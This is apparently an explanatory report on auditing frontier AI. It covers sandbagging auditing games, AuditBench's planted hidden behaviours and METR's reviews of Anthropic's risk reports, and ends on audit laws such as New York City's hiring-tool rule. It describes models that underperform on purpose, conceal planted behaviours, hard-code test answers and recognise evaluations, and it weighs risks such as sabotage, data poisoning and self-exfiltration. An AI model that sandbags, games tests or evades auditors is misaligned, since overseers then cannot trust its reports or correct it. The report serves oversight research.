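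Most of the auditors' errors came from black-box methods. Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model, and the auditors found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. They did find many apparent signs of deliberate failure in transcripts from models that were not underperforming on purpose. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspiciously close to 50%. Yew was a copy of the model the auditors used as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The layers made Yew look larger, so the auditors expected it to do better and read its ordinary failures as deliberate.

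Changing the prompt didn't help much either. The auditors hoped that a sandbagger's scores would jump when they found the right prompt, but innocent models also improved, sometimes after irrelevant additions. They never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from a harmless one. Black-box methods had mostly worked in the practice game, where the sandbaggers were cruder and the innocent models had no odd habits. There, the team caught one of the two sandbaggers, had some suspicion of the other, and accused no innocent model.

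White-box access gave better evidence, but the auditors didn't trust it. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to recognise dishonesty. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and were no use on Oak.

Training worked best. The auditors trained the model repeatedly on one correct worked answer from a test, then ran the test again. Cedar's scores rose so much that the auditors changed their minds about it. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, whereas the secret cue raised it by only 13. Training would therefore have revealed Oak's hidden ability but overstated it. Models with no hidden ability sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science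 test, and the auditors continued to suspect it.

An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't have to determine whether it was hiding anything. Training on one worked answer was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbaggers, but the answer had to come from the test in question. Training Oak on other tests revealed nothing about its hacking. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no worked answer to train on. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessors of leading models get only black-box access, so they couldn't use this method.

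Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team are too few to estimate how often any method would succeed. Before getting training access, the auditors detected one of the two sandbagging models. Even if those two were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 1% to 99%. The auditors couldn't repeat the game to get more data because they now knew the answers.

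### Replacing the auditors with a program

*AuditBench* uses an automated auditor because human auditors are scarce. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by planting and concealing each of 14 behaviours in four different ways. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind today's best. It examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

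| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also have it continue raw text, outside the chat format | about 35% |
| The same, with a second model supplying varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Also have it write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Also write the start of its replies, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Also adjust its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

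The three best sets of tools all used only inputs and outputs. But outsiders usually couldn't make full use of them through a company's chat page, which doesn't let customers write the start of the model's reply or remove the chat format. An auditor would have to ask for that access.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but slightly lowered it on the models with more effective concealment. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 lowered the success rate.

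Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint of this by picking up features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating.

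In other cases the investigator neglected a tool or relied on it too much. It never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When it had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, it asked only about a third as many questions of its own and missed behaviours that it would normally have found. Adjusting activations towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false reports.

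Some tests were more successful. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one group of tests, the investigator identified this in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. With each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16. A stronger investigator might make better use of all these tools, so the success rates are better evidence of how the tools compared in 2026 than of the limits of auditing.

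### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which offers one way to interpret such results. The auditor starts with a requirement, such as a limit on how often a model gives dangerous answers, and a presumption about whether the model meets it. The auditor gives up the presumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

If the auditor presumes that the model complies, two rates describe how well the audit works. The false positive rate is the chance of failing a model that complies, and the true positive rate is the chance of failing one that doesn't. The auditor sets the highest tolerable false positive rate, then looks for the rule that catches the most violations without exceeding it.

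Suppose the limit is 1% dangerous answers and the auditor tests the model on 500 requests drawn at random from real use. A model exactly at the limit would give five dangerous answers on average. If the auditor accepts at most a 5% chance of wrongly overturning the presumption, the outcomes are as follows.

| Dangerous answers in 500 | Auditor presumes compliance | Auditor presumes a violation |
|---|---|---|
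| 0 or 1 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 to 9 | Pass | Fail |
| 10 or more | Fail | Fail |

For a wide range of results, the verdict depends entirely on who bears the burden of proof. If models are presumed compliant, one that gives dangerous answers at twice the permitted rate would pass 46% of the time. If they are presumed to be in violation, a model with half the permitted rate would pass only 29% of the time.

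More tests would shrink both errors, but a company that benefits from the presumption has no reason to help the auditor run them. Cen and Alur point out that reversing the presumption would give the company a reason to help, because it would then need enough evidence to clear itself. A statistically significant result can overturn a presumption but can't confirm one, so they also criticise rules that ask for a "statistically significant" audit without stating the presumption, such as New York City's rules on hiring software.

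*AuditBench* cannot show how often auditing methods would report a planted trait in a model that has none, because all 56 of its models had one. The game that Marks and colleagues ran has the same limitation, since its only model also had something to find. This error rate matters because a method that finds a planted trait half the time is of little use if it also reports one in most models that have none. The sandbagging game did include three models that were not sandbagging, and its auditors at first wrongly judged that all three were.

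### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can rule one out. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed. Internal test results and details of the model's training help auditors decide where to look.

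White-box access might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against tailoring than asking the model many questions and finding no sign of it, because the model would apparently have nothing to base the tailoring on. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

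Cen and Alur hold that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit because it produces evidence that is definitely about the system being audited. Training data and code are less conclusive evidence, because the same data can produce very different models. Black-box tests are also cheaper, and an auditor can reuse them when the company changes its design. Cen and Alur think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors can't design a new procedure for every system.

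The two papers agree more than they first appear to. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient and can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. Their argument about conclusive evidence also doesn't rule out using the weights, because the weights belong to the particular model under audit just as its answers do. They oppose asking for the weights every time on grounds of cost, secrecy and security.

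Cen and Alur differ from Casper and colleagues over what an audit usually has to establish. Cen and Alur's main example is software that scores job applicants. An auditor can check whether it selects men and women at similar rates by estimating both rates from a sample, without needing the weights. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with rare or hidden failures, which a sample may not contain.

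For hidden traits, the experiments support Casper and colleagues. Cen and Alur write that people can misreport their preferences to an auditor, whereas black-box results for an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". Cedar is a counterexample, because its test answers were a poor guide to what it did once someone supplied the cue. The auditors exposed it only when they could train it. Cen and Alur do list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work elsewhere in their paper.

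*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another attempt to use training access to find hidden behaviours. The researchers took five models, each with a different planted behaviour, and trained each model on examples of all five behaviours in turn, but let the training change only 5% of its parameters. Four of the models picked up their own planted behaviour about as strongly as they would have in full training, and did not do so with the other behaviours. The exception was the model whose planted behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished. An auditor can only use this method to test for behaviours they have already thought of.

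*AuditBench* supports Cen and Alur on the narrower point that an auditor who gets the weights doesn't automatically find more. Several white-box tools made the investigator perform worse. Requiring deeper access would achieve little if auditors lacked the time and skill to use it. In the sandbagging game, the auditors had a useful signal from their probes and set it aside.

Neither *AuditBench* nor the sandbagging game gave auditors the training data or the developer's records, so they can't show how much outside-the-box access helps. Only one of the three experiments provided training data, and it was the one in which most auditors succeeded.

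### From planted traits to natural ones

Planted traits may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them by briefly training a finished model on one subject, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to plant three harmless traits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often.

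The trait was much easier to find in some models than in others. An activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) identified the trait 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Models that acquired the trait during a more realistic version of ordinary training were also often among the hardest to interpret. The tools generally did best when they could compare the model with a version that lacked the trait, which an outside auditor may not have. A high score in an auditing game may therefore depend a lot on how the organisers made the model.

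But planting a trait can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training used to plant a trait often damages a model's general abilities. They re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' model organisms (models with a trait planted for study), using a tool that translates intermediate activations into words. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly the tool revealed the trait (correlation 0.76). So a tool that fails on a damaged model might do better on one that kept its general abilities.

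The same uncertainty applies to sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without needing to reason about it. A real model might have to work out when and how to underperform, and could reveal this in its written reasoning. It might also resist the training that exposed Cedar. The experiment represents a developer who sets out to fool the auditors more realistically than it represents a fault that arises by accident.

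The most direct check is to try the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had a program search models' answers to real users' prompts for anything unexpected, then edit the prompts to find the cause. The model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 tries. When the program renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 tries, which showed that the names had caused the error.

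Karvonen and colleagues then asked another model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of three white-box tools than by just reading the conversation, although all three tools had helped in earlier auditing games. The researchers think planted traits stand out because they often show up in the activations as ideas that are nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt itself. The tools rarely showed that this part of the prompt had caused the behaviour.

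The tools may still be useful for finding hidden traits, which is a different task from predicting the effect of an edit. The experiment's results are more encouraging for black-box testing. Anyone who can query a model can edit a prompt and see what changes, and a full investigation cost only $1 to $2. But the program could investigate only what it detected in the answers, and Cedar's answers gave the auditors no clues.

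## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports: reading the document and working inside the company

Unlike the auditors in these experiments, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models, has had some access to the records and staff of a developer, Anthropic. METR reviews the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models pose a stated level of risk and gives its evidence. For some reviews METR read little more than the report, but for one it spent about eleven weeks inside the company.

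METR's reviews began with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. Three reviews from 2026 differ greatly in what METR saw and in what Anthropic let it publish.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Risks from automated research |
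| Anthropic's rating of the risk | Very low but not negligible | Low | Low |
| What METR saw | Unredacted report, a draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal version of the report | Private version of the report, internal data, about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over METR's text | Redaction and veto | Redaction and veto | Redaction of non-public information |
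| What Anthropic redacted | Details in one minor point, which METR reworded | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The reviews cover different risks and models, so access alone can't explain why their conclusions differ. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, is a closer match for the November review because both concern automated research. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. But Anthropic had built new models and written a new report by November, so comparing these two reviews doesn't isolate the effect of access either.

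### Opus 4.6: the full report and two dozen questions

Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Its report on Opus 4.6 considered eight ways this could happen, such as secretly doing poor safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying itself out of the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed with the overall rating of "very low but not negligible", but objected to parts of the argument.

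METR's most important objection was to the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR marked its view as "uncertain". It knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and thought there might be more. It also expected the model to recognise many test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how this evaluation awareness affected the results.

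METR also found the evidence about the model's abilities thin. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. The follow-up might have corrected a misunderstanding, or put pressure on the five to agree. The original answers were in the public system card, so METR could spot the change without special access by comparing the card with the risk report.

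METR dropped or downgraded some of its objections after Anthropic answered its questions privately. It had asked why the model refused to help with safety research less often than its predecessors, and dropped the point once Anthropic explained the cause. It had also worried that some training exercises might reward a model for seeking power. After Anthropic gave it more detail about an automated scan for such exercises, METR downgraded that objection from significant to minor. But METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises, which Anthropic had then given a basic manual check.

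Other answers raised new doubts. Anthropic disclosed that a test of how well the model could carry out a hidden side task had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide what it was doing, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar to Opus 4.5. After Anthropic privately described the changes in scale and training, METR thought they might be too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

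The review also improved the report. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and the revised report Anthropic shared on 3 March addressed two of METR's significant objections and six minor ones. METR assessed the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. It thought publishing them would do Anthropic some harm and tell the public little about the risk, although part of one could safely have been published. Ordinary readers can't make that judgement because they can't see the redacted text.

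A company can answer a reviewer's questions only with what it knows. METR wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR was right about public use, but Anthropic's files already contained a record of the January incident, which involved an early version of the model. Anthropic didn't find it until August, so it couldn't have told METR.

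### The misalignment section: the document alone

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the models the company developed between February and July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report was 186 pages long and raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The section on misalignment has eight main claims, some of them backed by further claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour in every context. It bases the latter claim partly on the results of its alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The section also includes a review of the argument by Claude, which is not independent because Claude is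 Anthropic's own model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

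Reviewers who have only the document can find gaps in the argument, for instance by asking whether the conclusion would still hold if the alignment tests were unreliable. But they can't establish whether Anthropic ran the tests as described or left out awkward results, so they have to make the same first two assumptions as everybody else. A report also goes out of date. Anthropic published this one in mid-August and in September withdrew its original explanation of the cyber-testing incidents, after experiments that a reader of the August text couldn't have known about.

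METR's name sometimes appears on work over which it had less control. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which had also appeared in Anthropic's system card. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses all this in a note at the top, but someone who knows only that METR assessed the model could easily assume the assessment was more thorough.

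### Eleven weeks inside the company

On 5 November METR published two documents based on much deeper access: a review of the August report's section on automated research, and the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Both address the concern that AI may speed up the development of its own successors until people can no longer keep up with the risks.

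According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 1,100 working hours. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Claude, mostly for analysing the data.

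Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and did not use them, so its evidence about them came from Anthropic's own scores and from people who had worked with the models.

METR's main public calculation uses the Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

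The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason METR gives is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points, the ratio would be only 1.4, even though the later rate is unchanged. Another possible reason METR gives is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

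Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the unreleased models rules out the explanation that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace. An outsider with only the public models could still have argued this. METR also learned when most employees could first use each model, which is the only date that can place a model Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others.

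Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the team would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement doesn't cover open-ended work, where correct answers are harder to define.

METR found the causes harder to establish. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

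Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this very little weight. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in the time it once took to set up one may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR worked out that one leading indicator put the speed-up at 1.97 times. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have been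 a more informative description than "less than two".

METR is right about this. The public sentence gave a firm answer to a question on which Anthropic was unsure, and it left out the part of the private text that suggested the opposite. The sentence wasn't false, since it matched the company's central estimate.

Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

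The private figures show why. If the true acceleration was centred on 1.97 and was about as uncertain as METR's own benchmark estimate, the chance that it exceeded 2 would be around 45%, or somewhat less for someone who shares Anthropic's view that its estimate was probably too high. A reader of the public version would have had no reason to think the chance was close to that.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Its statement was about the effect of AI, while METR's estimate that progress had doubled covers every cause. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. METR's estimate also describes October, by which time Anthropic had built newer models, so it doesn't prove that the company had crossed the threshold in July. But the uncertainty is far larger than the gap between 1.8 and 2, so the defence is better support for saying that nobody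 knows whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold than for saying that it hadn't.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold looked as if it had "already been crossed". On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

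METR found the difference in wording by comparing two versions of a report. A reviewer outside the company could have done this in an afternoon with the unredacted document, like the one METR had for Opus 4.6. METR's eleven weeks inside the company were more useful for estimating how fast the models were improving and why.

### The evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

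Readers can therefore check some of METR's conclusions much better than others. They can see how the estimate of 1.9 changes under different assumptions, but they have far less information for checking the estimate that AI causes 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

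METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore lose more by taking METR's word for it than they would if the evidence were a simple count, because other experts might interpret it differently but can't see it. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

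METR's review is still better than relying on Anthropic alone. METR has no product to sell, and it published its disagreement with the company's wording. But it is one small team that worked from records the company supplied, and nobody else can repeat its work. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

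### Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete assessment. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne gave the company until 4 December to supply it or justify each redaction.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She said it could provide neither the full text nor the missing information because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. Her one-page letter did not go through the redactions individually.

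Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it in confidence to a committee whose job was to scrutinise AI developers.

Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that competitors would learn from the missing details, but a committee that kept those details secret would not inform competitors. Each additional reader would add some risk of a leak, and the committee would need expert help, since the evidence puzzled even the researchers who produced it. But the committee could at least check whether the redacted evidence supports what METR wrote about it, which only Anthropic and METR can do now.

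### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, offers a common scale for such reviews. Its four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels rise as auditors get deeper access, examine more of the company over a longer time, and rely less on its unverified claims.

- Level 1 is an audit of particular systems within a limited time. The auditors see some non-public information but still depend heavily on what the company provides. This is roughly the best of current practice.
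- Level 2 requires deeper access, looks at the organisation as well as its systems, and gives auditors more ways to check the company's statements.
- Level 3 requires much more extensive checking, so that the result depends far less on the company's goodwill.
- Level 4 is continuous and has to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. It is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty.

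Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier model developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

METR's reviews are not full audits of a company, so they fit the scale only roughly. The October review of the misalignment section falls short of Level 1 because the reviewers had a non-public document but could not check its contents against anything else.

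The March review of Opus 4.6 is close to Level 1. METR asked Anthropic questions for several weeks and could compare the answers with its own tests of the model, which it had run for other purposes, but it depended on the company for nearly everything else.

The November review comes closest to Level 2. METR had internal data, a private version of the report and interviews with staff, and could check these sources against one another. But METR studied only one question and did not test the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse its requests. The review is best described as a Level 1 assessment with some of the access that Level 2 requires.

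None of the reviews comes near Level 3 or 4. If Anthropic had given METR false benchmark scores, METR might have noticed that they didn't fit the interviews, but it had no systematic way to check. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but the higher levels exist so that readers don't have to assume the company was honest.

The scale describes what the auditors can know, which may be quite different from what a reader can know. METR had the deepest access for the November assessment, but Anthropic also removed the most evidence from it. Outsiders can follow the reasoning of the March review more easily, although METR knew less when writing it.

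### Evaluators with a desk in the office

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would work inside the company, verify that it followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan.

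Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. It argued that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants expert evaluators who hold no shares in the company. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

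EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-member team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analyses. The loss of the veto is an improvement. METR wrote in March that it hoped to limit the company's control to redactions, and the terms in the November documents do that.

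The most forceful criticism came before these terms were public. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

On independence, Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may also come to adopt their views, a problem that critics of regulators call capture.

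The November documents are some evidence that Anthropic has not captured METR, since METR publicly disagreed with the company about its wording and its threshold. But they are not a hard test, because METR's main finding supported what Amodei was already saying. He had warned that AI was speeding up the development of AI, and used this to argue for slowing down. A better test would be a finding that embarrassed the company.

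The objection about staffing is easier to measure. METR put the equivalent of two and a half people on one question for eleven weeks and was left with an estimate between about 1.3 and 3. Six people are an improvement, but Amodei's proposal would have them check safety practices, incidents, training methods and finished models at a company that releases several major models a year. More staff would also not be enough by itself. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access. (Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

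The comparison with banks is weakest on authority. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss supervisors whose conclusions it dislikes. Only a law could give evaluators a right to access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to publish harsh findings, even if nobody threatens to withdraw that access.

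Cotra (2026) raises a different difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, where she speaks for herself and not for METR. She thinks evaluators can play a valuable part, but that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". An accountant checks a company's books against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about this that an outsider could confirm or refute. If a company's models do well on alignment tests, the company may simply have trained them to do so.

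Cotra's argument is also a reason not to hide the evidence, because experts who are still deciding what the rules should be need to see it and argue about it. If the rules were settled, the public could reasonably accept a qualified auditor's verdict without seeing the evidence behind it, as investors do with company accounts. The six METR employees at Anthropic can read much of the evidence, but the researchers elsewhere who might improve on their methods can't.

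## Laws that accept documents: New York City, the European Union, California and Illinois

No law requires Anthropic to give METR access. Governments that regulate AI mostly require companies to produce documents, and the laws differ in who, if anyone, must check those documents.

| Law | What the company produces | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit of a hiring tool, with a public summary | An independent auditor whom the employer hires |
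| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | Technical documentation and a declaration of conformity | The provider itself |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model documentation and, for the most capable models, a safety report | The European Commission, when it chooses to |
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework and transparency reports | Nobody routinely, but the Attorney General can sue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar documents | An independent auditor, every year |

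New York's law has the longest record, and it is a discouraging one.

### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or selects applicants for a job or promotion. Under the city Administrative Code's *Requirements for automated employment decision tools*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

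The audit is mainly a calculation, described in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate, the share of people it selected, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group to get its impact ratio.

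In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). The women's impact ratio is 47.0 divided by 48.0, or 0.98. The tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), the highest rate for any racial group. It selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so their impact ratio is 0.84.

American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a New York bias audit lacks the criterion that an ordinary audit compares evidence with. The department's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local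 Law 144.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. The department's example includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, but the smallest groups often get no figure.

Some tools score applicants without selecting any. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for all applicants, which may have little to do with who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, it has selected 16% of the men and 4% of the women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.25.

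### Whose applicants the auditor counts

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. This is a strength of the law because evidence from actual use doesn't rely on the fifth assumption, that a system acts in use as it did under test.

However, an employer that has never used the tool may publish an audit based on other employers' data. One that has used it may rely on data pooled from several employers, provided it contributed its own. The employers in the pool don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

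Pooling can hide a disparity completely, as in this made-up example:

| | Selected from group X | Selected from group Y | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.4 |
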